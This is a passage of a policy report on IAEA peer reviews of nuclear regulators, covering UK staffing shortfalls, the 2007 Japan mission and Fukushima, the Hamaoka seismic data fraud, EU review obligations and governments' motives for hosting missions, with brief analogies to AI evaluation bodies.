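HSE had permission and funding to increase its specialist radiation inspectors from five to nine. It ran six recruitment campaigns but still had fewer full-time equivalents than in 2019. Of the five specialists it had in January 2024, two were new and still in training. HSE blamed salaries about 25 per cent below those in industry and at other regulators. A proposal to reform its pay was awaiting a minister's approval. Nine other inspectors handled lower-risk radiation work alongside their general duties, each doing about ten radiation inspections a year. HSE had no plans to hire more of them.

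At SEPA, the unit that regulates radioactive substances was 35 per cent understaffed in 2019. Five years later, the equivalent of 10 of its 31 full-time posts was vacant, partly because some employees worked reduced hours. The unit had cut its workload to match its staffing, which SEPA thought could not go on for long. SEPA estimated that a similar post at England's Environment Agency paid about 30 per cent more.

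Even so, the team closed its 2019 recommendation that SEPA develop a competence framework, a training plan and a human resources plan. SEPA had produced the framework and was still developing the two plans. The 2019 recommendation did not cover filling posts, and the team addressed its new recommendation on salaries to the Scottish government, which has to approve pay supplements. But anyone who looked only at the closure rate would wrongly conclude that SEPA had solved its staffing problems.

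The health regulators had mixed results. England's Care Quality Commission expanded its radiation team from six to ten people and had filled every role by August 2023. The follow-up team attributed this to competitive salaries. Healthcare Improvement Scotland had two fully qualified inspectors for medical radiation, one of whom had moved to other duties. Healthcare Inspectorate Wales could manage only eight inspections a year across Wales and had not drawn up an inspection programme because it lacked resources. The commission's success suggests that pay explains much of the hiring trouble at HSE and SEPA, though the three organisations were not looking for identical specialists.

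The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites, did much better than HSE. Eight of the 2019 findings were addressed to ONR alone, and the team closed all of them, including two where it expected ONR to finish the remaining work. Nine of the 14 findings left open were addressed at least partly to HSE. ONR specialises in nuclear matters, while HSE has to weigh radiation work against the many other workplace hazards it inspects. Both HSE and SEPA also said that ONR paid better than they did.

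Some findings stay open because the regulator disagrees with them. HSE considered approving calibration services for radiation instruments and decided against it, partly because it did not think this was a regulator's job. It also declined to collect workers' radiation doses more often, saying that this would burden employers and give it data it would not use. Both findings were suggestions, and such refusals help explain why suggestions were closed at a much lower rate than recommendations.

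A finding addressed to several bodies may also stay open because one or two of them have not acted on it. Seven regulators were supposed to develop procedures for keeping their guidance in line with IAEA standards. Five did, but HSE and its counterpart in Northern Ireland did not, so the recommendation stayed open.

The UK government replied in October 2024 with *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow up mission 2024* (2024). It reported that the team had closed 19 of the 24 recommendations but did not give the lower figure for suggestions. It acknowledged that three of the four new recommendations concerned resources but announced no measures to deal with them. It promised to report on the new and open recommendations at the next mission, "at a mutually agreed time". The government had earlier said that missions usually take place every ten years, which would put the next one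 in about 2029, a decade after reviewers first told HSE to hire more inspectors.

### Findings in large and small systems

China has a different staffing problem. It had 32 reactors in operation when an IRRS team visited in 2016, and 59 when the next team came in July 2025, with another 32 under construction. The reviewers warned that the regulator's staff must keep pace with this growth, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*. The team's leader, Mark Foy, a former chief executive of Britain's ONR, called the regulator strong and competent but said it would have to recruit and train a significant number of people in the coming years.

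The policy discussions in China covered two topics, the shortage and the effect of artificial intelligence on regulation. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the team's main recommendations and suggestions were for China to document how it develops inspection plans for nuclear facilities, set up a full programme for overseeing safety culture, clarify its strategies for protecting people in an emergency, and keep its rules in line with the latest IAEA standards. None of these was about staffing. The team also recognised the regulator's use of AI tools in decision-making and oversight as a good practice.

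Lithuania has a much smaller system, with two reactors that it is dismantling, storage for waste and spent fuel, and the usual medical and industrial radiation sources. One authority regulates nuclear safety and another regulates radiation protection. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a 12-member team spent 12 days there in May 2026 and found no significant challenges. The team advised the two authorities to coordinate better, for instance on radioactive sources that companies use both inside and outside nuclear facilities. It also proposed more measures of whether inspections work, and regular tests of the emergency response against preset criteria. The nuclear regulator, VATESI, announced the full report less than two months after the visit (*Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*, 2026).

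The advice to Jordan was more basic. According to World Nuclear News, the mission advised the regulator not only to modernise its records but also to develop its management system further, carry out its core functions more consistently and strengthen some of its safety requirements.

The smallest of these systems belongs to the IAEA itself. Its internal regulator oversees the use of radiation at the agency's laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, and in its activities elsewhere. The ten experts who reviewed the regulator in 2024 found it well established, the IAEA reported, but their recommendations were fairly fundamental. The regulator needed to develop an inspection programme, finish documenting its management system and formally adopt its licensing procedures. The agency needed a safety policy suited to its own work and a review of whether the regulator had enough people and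 money. The team also advised the agency to consider formalising the regulator's independence, since the regulator is part of the organisation it oversees.

The IAEA publishes the safety standards and knows them as well as any organisation. Its own regulator still had some of the same gaps that missions find elsewhere, so knowing what the standards require is not enough to meet them. Large regulators have gaps too, and reviewers found room to improve inspection planning in Britain and China as well as at the IAEA. A missing procedure matters far more, though, in a country with 59 reactors than in an organisation with a few laboratories.

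### The higher figure for plant operators

Since 1982, the IAEA has also sent Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) to nuclear power plants to review how operators run them. In an analysis of 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018, the IAEA found that operators had resolved over 95 per cent of findings or made satisfactory progress on them. The follow-up usually took place 18 months after the first visit, sooner than the two to four years usually suggested to IRRS hosts.

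The two percentages measure different things. The OSART figure counts every finding on which progress was satisfactory, whereas an IRRS team can record some progress and still leave a finding open. In the United Kingdom, at least eight of the 14 open findings had seen partial progress, including one on which five of seven regulators had acted. Counting those eight as successes would have raised the British rate from 67 to 86 per cent.

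Operators may still be quicker to act. A plant manager can usually change a maintenance procedure or retrain a crew without waiting for a ministry or parliament, and the company can pay for it. The OSART analysis has the same bias as the IRRS one, though, because both cover only hosts that had a follow-up.

### Do missions make anyone safer?

We found no independent study of whether IRRS missions improve safety, though one may exist. The evaluations described so far come from the IAEA, its review teams and host governments. According to the IAEA brochure *Supporting Member States*, the agency set up a committee in 2016 to monitor the effectiveness of all its safety and security reviews, but the committee is internal.

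An outside researcher could learn little from accident records about whether missions improve safety. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that most countries would have none with or without a mission. A single accident also proves little about the programme as a whole, even one like Fukushima, which happened four years after Japan hosted a mission. The countries that invite reviewers may also be the ones that already take safety most seriously, in which case a simple comparison with other countries would overstate the missions' effect.

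Measuring the regulator's work before and after a mission would be more practical. Researchers could count its inspections and vacant posts, and track how long serious violations go uncorrected. They could then compare countries that hosted a mission early with similar countries that hosted one later. This would show whether regulators had done more than revise their documents, though not directly whether people were safer.

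According to the British follow-up report, HSE carried out about as many radiation inspections in the four years after the 2019 mission as it had before, for both high-risk and lower-risk work. The pandemic may have held the number down. HSE did not expect an improvement in the short term because it still could not find the inspectors it needed.

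## Why did the 2007 review of Japan miss what Fukushima exposed?

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. About 46 minutes later a tsunami reached the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, overwhelmed its defences and knocked out nearly all its electric power. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could no longer cool the three reactors that had been running, and all three melted down. Less than four years earlier, an IRRS mission had reviewed the regulator that oversaw the plant and found it independent enough to meet the IAEA's requirements. The mission's report is public, so readers can compare its findings with what investigators concluded after the accident.

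### The June 2007 mission

An IAEA team spent six days, from 25 to 30 June 2007, reviewing Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) lists ten outside experts from nine countries, two IAEA staff members and an administrative assistant. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's regulator, led the team, with Jukka Laaksonen of Finland as his deputy. Japan had asked for a review of nuclear power plants only, without radiation protection.

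A smaller group had spent four days in Tokyo in February reading the self-assessment and choosing topics. In June, the full team split into two groups and spent Monday to Wednesday hearing and discussing presentations by Japanese officials. On Thursday, four reviewers visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a TEPCO plant on the opposite coast from Fukushima, while the others interviewed officials and industry bodies in Tokyo. The team gave NISA its draft at 12:30 p.m. on Friday.

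After the February visit, the reviewers wanted the main mission to have "sufficient contact with reality". They proposed meeting the plant operators, local governments and non-governmental organisations, among others. NISA and the team then agreed on a list. The team's visits included the power companies' federation and an industry safety institute, but no local government or non-governmental organisation.

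### How the team judged NISA's independence

NISA was part of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Both the energy agency and the ministry promoted nuclear power. The minister signed reactor licences after NISA reviewed the applications.

Under GS-R-1, the IAEA's requirements at the time, a regulator had to be "effectively independent" of bodies that promote nuclear technology. The team concluded that NISA was effectively independent from the energy agency. It therefore treated the requirement as met and added only a suggestion that the legislation could reflect this "more clearly in future".

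The team had some grounds for its conclusion. The law obliged the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body under the Cabinet Office, rechecked NISA's licensing work and could demand reports from it. But a legal duty is weak evidence of what a minister does when a safety measure would close a profitable reactor, and the reviewers described no case in which the two aims had conflicted. Their finding also concerned only NISA's independence from the energy agency. It left open whether NISA was independent of its parent ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

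The report's chapter on staffing contains another warning sign. NISA employed some specialists for the rest of their careers, but its "policy makers" were ministry recruits who changed jobs every two or three years and could move to other departments of the ministry. The reviewers worried about losing expertise, though they thought the loss might be temporary because people could come back. They did not discuss how these moves might affect NISA's independence. An official who expects to work next for a department that promotes nuclear power has a reason not to antagonise it. Reviewers of an AI evaluation body housed in a ministry that promotes the AI industry would need to examine staff career paths as well as the body's statutes.

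The team's concern about NISA's relations with the power companies was almost the opposite of regulatory capture. It had the impression that NISA "seems to direct and overrule operating organizations" instead of listening to them, and it advised building more trust. It praised as a good practice NISA's "relationship management" programme, which included meetings between the head of NISA and the presidents of the power companies.

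The team made 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions, and identified 17 good practices. It gave high priority to five pieces of advice:

- Clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, especially in preparing safety guides.
- Continue work on how human and organisational factors affect safety.
- Develop a strategic plan for staffing.
- Continue to foster relations with industry that are frank and open yet formal.
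- Continue developing NISA's management system.

Three of the five asked NISA to continue something it was already doing. None dealt with independence, natural hazards or severe accidents.

### What investigators found after March 2011

According to Claims Journal (2016), investigators appointed by the government, parliament and private bodies blamed the accident on complacency about safety, poor crisis management, a failure to keep up with international standards, and collusion between regulators and the nuclear industry. Critics in Japan often describe the old regulators as "captives" of the power companies. In *劣化する原子力規制* ("Deteriorating nuclear regulation"), a presentation for the environmental group FoE Japan, 満田 (2026) applies the term to both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission.

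A regulator can be strict about welds and paperwork while avoiding demands that would be expensive for the industry. This is how NISA could overrule companies in 2007 and still turn out to have colluded with them. The 2007 report is consistent with this explanation. It describes close attention to hardware and many detailed decisions by NISA, alongside voluntary arrangements for the worst accidents.

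An IAEA fact-finding team visited Japan from 24 May to 2 June 2011. *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (IAEA, 2011) concludes that the tsunami hazard had been underestimated. After 2002, the expected tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi rose to 5.7 metres and the plant received extra protection, but nobody changed the licensing documents, and NISA did not review or approve the extra measures. The team estimated that the 2011 waves were more than 14 metres high.

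Floods are particularly dangerous because damage rises sharply once water passes the defences. At Fukushima, the waves reached deep into the buildings and disabled pumps, instruments and power supplies together. One emergency diesel generator survived, and it supplied two reactors that were already shut down. The team also found that preparations for severe accidents did not adequately cover failures in several reactors at once. It called on Japan to update its regulations using the IAEA's criteria and methods for earthquakes, tsunamis and other external flooding.

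### What the 2007 team saw but graded lightly

The reviewers had noticed that Japan had no legal requirements for severe accidents, meaning those worse than a plant's designers had to provide for, because the authorities considered preventive measures sufficient. NISA had "strongly requested" that companies prepare for severe accidents, but they did so voluntarily.

The team responded with its eighth suggestion, that NISA "should continue to develop" a systematic approach to severe accidents, which was mild advice for such a large gap. In another chapter, the team concluded that Japan's regulations and standards "cover all aspects of the safety for nuclear power plants", which is hard to reconcile with its observation about severe accidents.

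The choice of standards may explain part of this. A recommendation has to rest on a Safety Requirement. The team's reference list contains the requirements on legal infrastructure and management systems, several guides to regulatory work, and the Safety Fundamentals, but not the IAEA's requirements on reactor design and site evaluation, which already existed. For its suggestion on severe accidents, the team cited two general paragraphs that require a regulator to match the depth of its review to the hazard. It could have argued that voluntary measures fell short of those paragraphs too, but a specific requirement on severe accidents would have made the case much easier.

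The 2007 report does not mention tsunamis. The reviewers asked how NISA handled a revised guide on earthquake design, and they noted that a large earthquake in 1995 had led to better standards. On 16 July 2007, eighteen days after the team's trip to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, an earthquake shook that plant harder than its designers had allowed for. The IAEA issued the report in December without discussing the earthquake. The omission is understandable because the report describes the system as the team found it in June, but it left out new evidence that Japanese assumptions about natural hazards could be wrong.

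### Which explanations hold up

The review's narrow scope explains little of what it missed. Japan had asked the team to review nuclear power plants, and Fukushima Daiichi was one. The team did not examine plans for evacuating the public because emergency preparedness was not among the eight modules, but better plans would not have prevented the plant from flooding.

The short visit matters more. The programme set aside two and a half hours on Monday afternoon to discuss NISA's place in the government, while one group of reviewers was in another room discussing the licensing of new plants. An interview with the energy agency followed on Thursday. That is enough time to learn how the agencies were organised, but hardly enough to find out how officials behave under pressure.

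The team also relied heavily on what the law required and what NISA told it, which is the most convincing explanation for its finding on independence. NISA had presented its own independence as a key topic in February, so the reviewers were aware of the issue. They heard the regulator's account, checked it against the statutes and accepted it. They treated past cover-ups by power companies similarly. In their report, they praised the government for exposing the cover-ups and recorded NISA's statement that it had seen no further signs of them since it improved its inspections.

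Courtesy may have softened the report's wording, and its praise is generous. NISA also commented on the draft before the exit meeting, but without an earlier version we cannot tell whether this changed any finding. Still, the team was blunt in places. It recommended that inspectors be able to enter plants and question staff at any time, although the law then limited formal inspections to set periods and some access depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. It also told NISA to clarify its authority to shut down a badly run plant. The team could therefore have written more bluntly about severe accidents if it had thought the matter urgent.

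Japan was slow to act on some of the advice, and inspectors' access was still a problem nine years later. But even if Japan had fully carried out all ten recommendations, none would have required TEPCO to prepare for a higher wave. One that came fairly close recommended that NISA make sure companies learned from events at foreign plants, because the team had found that these usually did not lead to countermeasures in Japan. A company that took this seriously might have looked at floods abroad, though the report's own examples were pipe breaks and clogged filters.

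An IRRS team does not calculate wave heights or inspect sea walls, so nobody should blame the 2007 team for failing to predict a 14-metre tsunami. But the team was reviewing the regulator's work, which included checking the companies' assumptions about tsunamis. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO had strengthened the plant against a higher wave, and NISA had not reviewed the changes. A reviewer could have discovered this by choosing one hazard at one plant and asking for every document NISA held on it, but the team's programme had no such exercise. Its members studied how licensing worked in general and saw an example of the large set of documents that a company submits, but the unreviewed measures lay outside the licensing process.

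### No sign of a follow-up mission

A follow-up mission would normally have come between June 2009 and June 2011, but there is no sign that Japan hosted one before the accident. The 2007 report sets no date for a return visit. The IAEA team that came in 2011 used the last of its 15 conclusions to call for a follow-up to the 2007 mission in light of the lessons of Fukushima. The next IRRS mission came in January 2016 and reviewed a different regulator, because Japan had abolished NISA by then.

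The IAEA could not have insisted on an earlier return, a limitation that governments debated after the accident. A follow-up in 2009 or 2010 would have raised the question of inspectors' access with Japanese officials again. It would probably have done less about severe accidents, because the reviewers had only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach, and NISA could have satisfied them by showing them some further studies.

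### What a better review could have changed

A better review in 2007 would have lasted about two weeks, used more reviewers and applied the IAEA's standards on design and siting. The reviewers could have spoken to critics of the industry and former NISA officials, and traced several safety decisions from the first warning to the final measure. The evidence that the actual team collected would have been enough for them to recommend that Japan take the regulator out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power and make preparations for severe accidents compulsory.

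The government would then have had three years and eight months before the tsunami. Japan's later experience suggests that this was too little time for major reform. Even after the Fukushima disaster, Japan took about four years to turn the 2016 mission's advice on inspection law into a new inspection programme. In 2007, a government that saw no urgency would probably have taken longer or declined to make the changes.

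Some useful measures need no new law. The 2011 IAEA team advised plants to keep simple backup equipment, such as mobile sources of power, compressed air and water, in a safe place and to train staff to use it. NISA could have pressed companies to buy such equipment within months. It would have given the staff at Fukushima Daiichi more options, but it might not have saved the reactors, because the staff there were working in darkness among debris, with almost no instruments and damaged communications.

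No review could have supplied the political will or settled the scientific question of how high a tsunami might be. On tsunami height, reviewers could only have asked whether anyone independent of TEPCO had examined the company's estimate.

### A new regulator and the 2016 mission

Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012 as an independent commission, outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It combined regulatory functions that several bodies had shared. Under a "no return" rule, staff who join its secretariat are not supposed to go back to the ministries that promote nuclear energy. This rule addresses the career problem that the 2007 team passed over.

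The second mission, from 11 to 22 January 2016, was twice as long as the first and much broader. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), 19 experts from 17 countries reviewed nearly everything the authority regulated, including research reactors, fuel factories and waste. They did not review medical uses, transport, off-site emergency plans or the work then under way at Fukushima Daiichi, although they watched inspectors there.

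Philippe Jamet, a French regulatory commissioner, led the team. He had given the closing remarks for the IAEA at the 2007 exit meeting and was deputy leader of its fact-finding team in 2011. He therefore knew the history well, but he also had some connection to the earlier verdict on NISA.

The reviewers recognised the creation of an independent and transparent regulator as a good practice. They also praised the regulator for quickly bringing the lessons of the accident, including those on natural hazards and severe accidents, into Japan's legal framework. The law now required companies to do what NISA had only asked of them.

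Two criticisms were familiar, one about inspections and the other about skills. The team advised Japan to change its legislation to make inspections more effective, and Claims Journal reported that Jamet complained to reporters about how inflexible the inspection rules were. The 2007 team had already recommended that inspectors be given access at any time and suggested letting the regulator change the type and frequency of inspections without changing the law. On skills, the IAEA (2016) stated that the authority needed more technical competence as reactors prepared to restart, and the mission advised it to attract experienced staff and train them better.

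### Inspection reform and the 2026 mission

A follow-up team spent eight days in Japan in January 2020. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Japan had strengthened its inspections with a new programme that gave inspectors unannounced access at any time. This dealt with the recommendation on access that foreign reviewers had first made in 2007, more than twelve years earlier. The IAEA said Japan still had work to do on the authority's management system, on protecting workers from radiation, and on transport safety, including regular emergency exercises.

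The latest mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, with 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff. The Nuclear Regulation Authority summarises the main findings in its annual report, *原子力規制委員会の取組* (2026). The reviewers credited the authority with clear leadership and transparent decisions. They called its meetings with all nuclear operators to review emergency drill results a good practice that could be a model for other countries.

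The review team also advised the authority to match its effort more consistently to the size of the risk, particularly in licensing. The authority had identified this weakness in its self-assessment and put remedies in its action plan before the team arrived. The team also gave advice on a multi-year personnel strategy and on the government's role in making recruitment and staff transfers more flexible. The IAEA sent the final report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026), and the authority put it online within a week.

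Some advice has come up repeatedly. A dash in the table means the subject was not among the main points in the published summary.

| Mission | Inspectors' access | Staff | Management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Allow inspections at any time | Draw up a workforce plan | Put the system into practice |
| 2016 | Change the law | Attract and train competent people | Complete and fully implement it |
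| 2020 (follow-up) | New programme gives access at any time | – | Fully implement the new system |
| 2026 | – | Adopt a strategy for several years | Improve its documentation and use |

Problems with inspectors' access had a clear legal remedy, but staffing and management systems need constant work, so repeated advice on them does not mean that Japan did nothing. The later teams were also reviewing a different organisation from NISA. JAIF (2026), the site of Japan's nuclear industry association, reported that the authority adopted a personnel strategy in September 2026 to deal with the ageing of its technical staff.

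In a May 2026 presentation for FoE Japan, 満田 took a less favorable view of the authority than the reviewers did, arguing that it meets repeatedly with operators and their trade association but never with critical experts or citizens' groups. 満田 also accused it of accepting companies' assessments without checking the underlying data, citing a reactor at the Takahama plant, and of going along with looser limits on reactor age. FoE Japan campaigns against nuclear power, and the Takahama example comes from a citizens' group suing to close old reactors. Still, the complaint about unchecked data deserves attention because of what happened at another plant.

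### The data fraud at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric Power wanted to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a stretch of the Pacific coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company had to show how strongly the ground might shake, which determines how robust the plant must be. After a nine-year review, the authority accepted a maximum of 1,200 gal, or about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, in September 2023, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

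The company had told the authority that it generated 20 sets of seismic waves and chose the one closest to the average as representative. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees actually picked the wave they wanted first, then selected 19 others that made it look average. A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208, but lacked the material to judge the other 17. Staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

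The authority did not discover the fraud in its nine-year review. An informant reported it in February 2025, and the authority began questioning Chubu Electric in May. The company admitted the problem publicly on 5 January 2026, three weeks before the IRRS team arrived. The authority halted its review of the two reactors and ordered the company to explain. It has also promised to consider how to improve its own review process.

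Unlike the regulator at Fukushima Daiichi, the authority examined the hazard at Hamaoka at great length and acted against the company once it had evidence. But its independence from the ministry did not protect it from false data from the operator, and an IRRS team that spends twelve days on an entire regulatory system is even less likely to catch such a deception. A team can ask whether the regulator obtains raw data, repeats some calculations itself and protects people who report wrongdoing. The same questions would apply to an AI evaluation body that relies on developers' test results.

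The 2007 team did look at the protection of informants. After a fatal accident at a fuel factory in 1999, Japan created a legal channel through which nuclear workers could report problems directly to the regulator. By the time of the mission, workers had sent about 36 reports, several of which revealed failings by operators, including falsified data at TEPCO. The reviewers called the channel commendable and urged NISA to keep it. NISA's successor still had such a channel in 2025, and the Hamaoka informant used it.

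In September 2026 Chubu Electric withdrew its restart applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. Japanese media reported on 1 December that the authority's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that it was expected to penalise the company before the end of the year (张, 2026, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*).

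## What makes a country accept a review and publish it?

The IAEA can recommend an IRRS mission to a government but cannot impose one, and the government decides whether anyone else sees the report. EU law, however, obliges member states to invite foreign reviewers at least once every ten years. Elsewhere, reviewers come only if the government sees some advantage in having them.

### What EU law requires

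The EU duty is older than the Fukushima accident. It first appeared in Article 9(3) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009), which governments had to write into national law by July 2011. In 2014 the Council amended that directive with a second one, 2014/87/Euratom, which moved the duty to a new Article 8e and added two more kinds of review.

| Review | When a member state must invite it | Publication | Action on findings |
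|---|---|---|---|
| National framework and regulator, Article 8e(1) | At least every 10 years | Not required, but the state reports the outcome to other members and the European Commission | Not specified |
| One safety topic, assessed by all members together, Article 8e(2) and (3) | At least every 6 years, starting in 2017 | Required | "Appropriate follow-up measures" |
| After a serious accident, Article 8e(4) | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | Not specified |

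Article 8e(1) does not specify who should carry out the ten-year review. Two IAEA officials told NucNet, a nuclear news agency, that the IRRS had become the "preferred choice" of EU states for this purpose. An IRRS mission suits them well because it includes both the self-assessment and the peer review that the directive requires. The state may also choose which "segments" of its system to open to reviewers, so a mission of limited scope can meet the requirement.

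EU countries without nuclear installations must also comply with Article 8e, because the directive exempts them from several technical articles but not from that one. The EU's directive on radioactive waste sets a similar ten-year duty for national waste programmes, for which the IAEA offers a separate review.

If a government never invites reviewers, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice. Once the reviewers have left, the Commission has much less to enforce, because Article 8e(1) does not oblige the government to publish the report, carry out the advice or host a follow-up mission.

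### The proposals of June 2011

Three months after the Fukushima accident, ministers met at the IAEA in Vienna. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, asked countries with nuclear power to agree to regular reviews of their plants, emergency preparedness and regulators. In his speech, published by the IAEA, he suggested reviewing one in ten of the world's plants, chosen at random, over about three years. Operators would not know whether their plant was next, which would give them another reason to keep standards high. Governments would consent in advance, so nobody would have to amend a treaty.

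Random selection makes sense for plants, because there are many of them and reviewers can visit only a few, but it does little for regulators, since a country with nuclear plants usually has one main authority overseeing them. For regulators, the IAEA's report on the conference (2011) instead records suggestions that the IRRS become mandatory for every country operating or building nuclear power plants, with a review every ten years and public results. A milder idea was to publish which nuclear countries had hosted reviews and which had not.

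The ministers promised much less. Their declaration, which diplomats had negotiated beforehand in five rounds of talks, only stressed the benefits of periodic reviews and asked Amano to draft an action plan.

### How the action plan lost its commitments

The IAEA circulated several drafts of the plan in August 2011, and Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) compares the third draft with the earlier ones.

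| Subject | Earlier proposal | Draft of 29 August 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews in general | Countries would "commit to periodically invite" them | Countries are "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them |
| Reviews of plant operation (OSART) | Each nuclear country would host at least one within three years | The same, with the word "voluntarily" added |
| Random selection and the one-in-ten target | Proposed by Amano in June | Gone, having been dropped earlier |
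| Expected effect | "A significant step forward" if robustly implemented | Sentence deleted |

Canada's representative told the IAEA's board that the draft plan would look like a "timid response", Industrial Info Resources reported. The board approved the plan in September, and all member states endorsed it on 22 September, according to the IAEA (2013). The final text kept the weaker wording on peer reviews, which the UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013) reproduces.

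Diplomats told Reuters that the United States, India, Pakistan and China were among the countries stressing the primary role of national authorities, while France wanted stricter international action. A French minister said that some countries were wary "for reasons of sovereignty", according to CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests*. Britain also supported more reviews and compared them to the work of the International Monetary Fund. But France and Britain, then both EU members, already had to invite reviewers every ten years, so a worldwide duty would have added little to their obligations.

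Less than six months after Fukushima, one Western diplomat thought governments were becoming less willing to act as the accident faded from memory. If a serious AI accident made governments willing to accept compulsory reviews of their AI bodies, that willingness would probably be similarly brief.

### Would compulsory reviews work?

The sovereignty argument against mandatory review is that national authorities license reactors and answer to their own citizens if something goes wrong, and a foreign review could blur that responsibility. For instance, a regulator could cite a favourable report to deflect criticism. But IRRS advice is not binding, so requiring countries to listen to it would take away very little of their authority.

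A more practical objection concerns candour. Because reviewers depend so heavily on what their hosts tell them, an unwilling government could satisfy a legal duty with polished documents and well-rehearsed staff, and the team would leave knowing little more than when it arrived. Compulsion would then achieve least in the countries it was meant for. (The diplomats quoted by Reuters argued about national responsibility. The point about candour is an inference from how missions work.)

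A voluntary service can miss the countries that most need it. According to the 2011 conference report, some states had never asked for a review, and others had hosted one without a follow-up. A government may stay away because it fears the findings, or because its regulator has too few people to prepare. In its magazine's coverage of the conference, the American Nuclear Society reported the same concern and said the IAEA expected peer pressure to bring in more countries.

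Fukushima did little to support the case for compulsory missions, because Japan had voluntarily invited one in 2007. A requirement to host follow-up missions would have been more relevant, because it could have brought the reviewers back before the tsunami. Governments that oppose compulsory missions may still accept voluntary ones. The United States and China, for example, have each hosted reviewers twice.

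The EU's experience could help test the argument that compulsory reviews make hosts less candid. Researchers could compare missions to EU states, which must host them, with missions to countries under no obligation, and count how many of the findings each host had already admitted in its self-assessment. If the EU hosts had admitted far fewer, the argument would have some support. If they had not, the result would be less conclusive, because EU governments agreed to the duty themselves and may be unusually willing hosts.

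### How much of the world do missions cover?

The IAEA recommends, but does not require, the ten-year interval proposed in 2011. In its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025), the agency says it will keep encouraging countries to request missions and follow-ups on that cycle.

A universal duty to host reviews would have strained the service, which averages about eight visits a year. Reuters counted 29 countries with nuclear power in 2011. If each had hosted one mission and one follow-up per decade, the IAEA would have had to make about six visits a year. Covering all 151 countries that belonged to the agency at the time would have required about 30. The EU's 27 members alone would account for five or six visits a year if they all chose the IRRS and hosted follow-ups.

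Many governments evidently see some benefit in being reviewed. The IAEA carried out four missions and three follow-ups in 2024, and by June 2025 it had more than 21 requests for 2025 and 2026. The missions it planned for 2025 were to China, Hungary, Kenya, Norway, Spain, Thailand and Uganda. Only Hungary and Spain had an EU obligation, and Kenya, Norway, Thailand and Uganda have no nuclear power plants.

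One large gap is in the United States, which has more power reactors than any other country. Its next mission will not cover them, so the interval since the 2014 review of their regulation will be well over the recommended ten years. In his written vote, *SECY-24-0076*, US nuclear commissioner Crowell acknowledged that there was "much to gain" from a full-scope mission.

Other countries invite reviewers late. The IAEA divides the introduction of nuclear power into three phases: considering it, preparing for it, and building the first plant. It reports that some newcomers wait until the third phase to request an IRRS mission, when a weak law or an understaffed regulator is harder to correct. The agency now offers an additional mission to encourage them to start in the second phase.

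The IAEA also keeps profiles of how countries regulate radiation safety. Of the 112 member states with a published profile, 88 rate as satisfactory or better. The other 24 would be a sensible place to look for countries that need a mission and have not had one, though the profiles cover only part of nuclear regulation.

### Why countries volunteer

The best evidence on motives comes from the United States, where Nuclear Regulatory Commission members explained in writing their votes on a second mission. Reputation was a prominent motive. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano’s comments on SECY-24-0076*, called the commission the "gold standard" of nuclear regulation and argued that keeping this reputation helps the United States cooperate with other countries on nuclear development. Chairman Wright, in *SECY-24-0076*, saw the mission as an opportunity to reaffirm American leadership and strengthen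 public trust. Hanson thought the commission's international presence was increasingly important as more countries took up nuclear energy.

The staff paper by Gavrilas contains a clear sign of peer pressure. In 2022 the commissioners told their staff to consider hosting a mission soon and to carry out a self-assessment. In the same decision they told the staff what to say if other countries asked about the IRRS at the next review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The staff were to praise the missions and promise that the commission would decide its next steps after the self-assessment. The commissioners evidently expected the question and did not want to answer with a plain no.

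Another documented motive is learning, both for host countries and for those that send reviewers. Gavrilas writes that the commission supports missions partly to gain insights for its own programmes. The IAEA lists reviewers' growing expertise among the service's benefits. The UK government reported that in 2013 Britain's nuclear regulator was providing experts for around four missions a year, which gave its staff regular chances to see how other countries handled familiar problems.

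A regulator may also want a mission because it is short of money, though we have only indirect evidence for this. Reviewers in Belgium's second round noted that the country needed to secure enough funds and expertise for its regulator, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Teams in Australia and Britain gave similar advice. A regulator's managers can foresee such a finding when they recommend inviting a team, but few would write down that they wanted outside help in getting money from their own finance ministry.

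It is also an inference that governments accept reviews to reassure neighbours and lenders. A public report by foreign experts gives people across the border better evidence than the government's own assurances. A bank financing a country's first nuclear plant has an interest in whether the regulator is competent, since a badly supervised project can face long delays. Neither argument shows that a particular government invited a review team for that reason.

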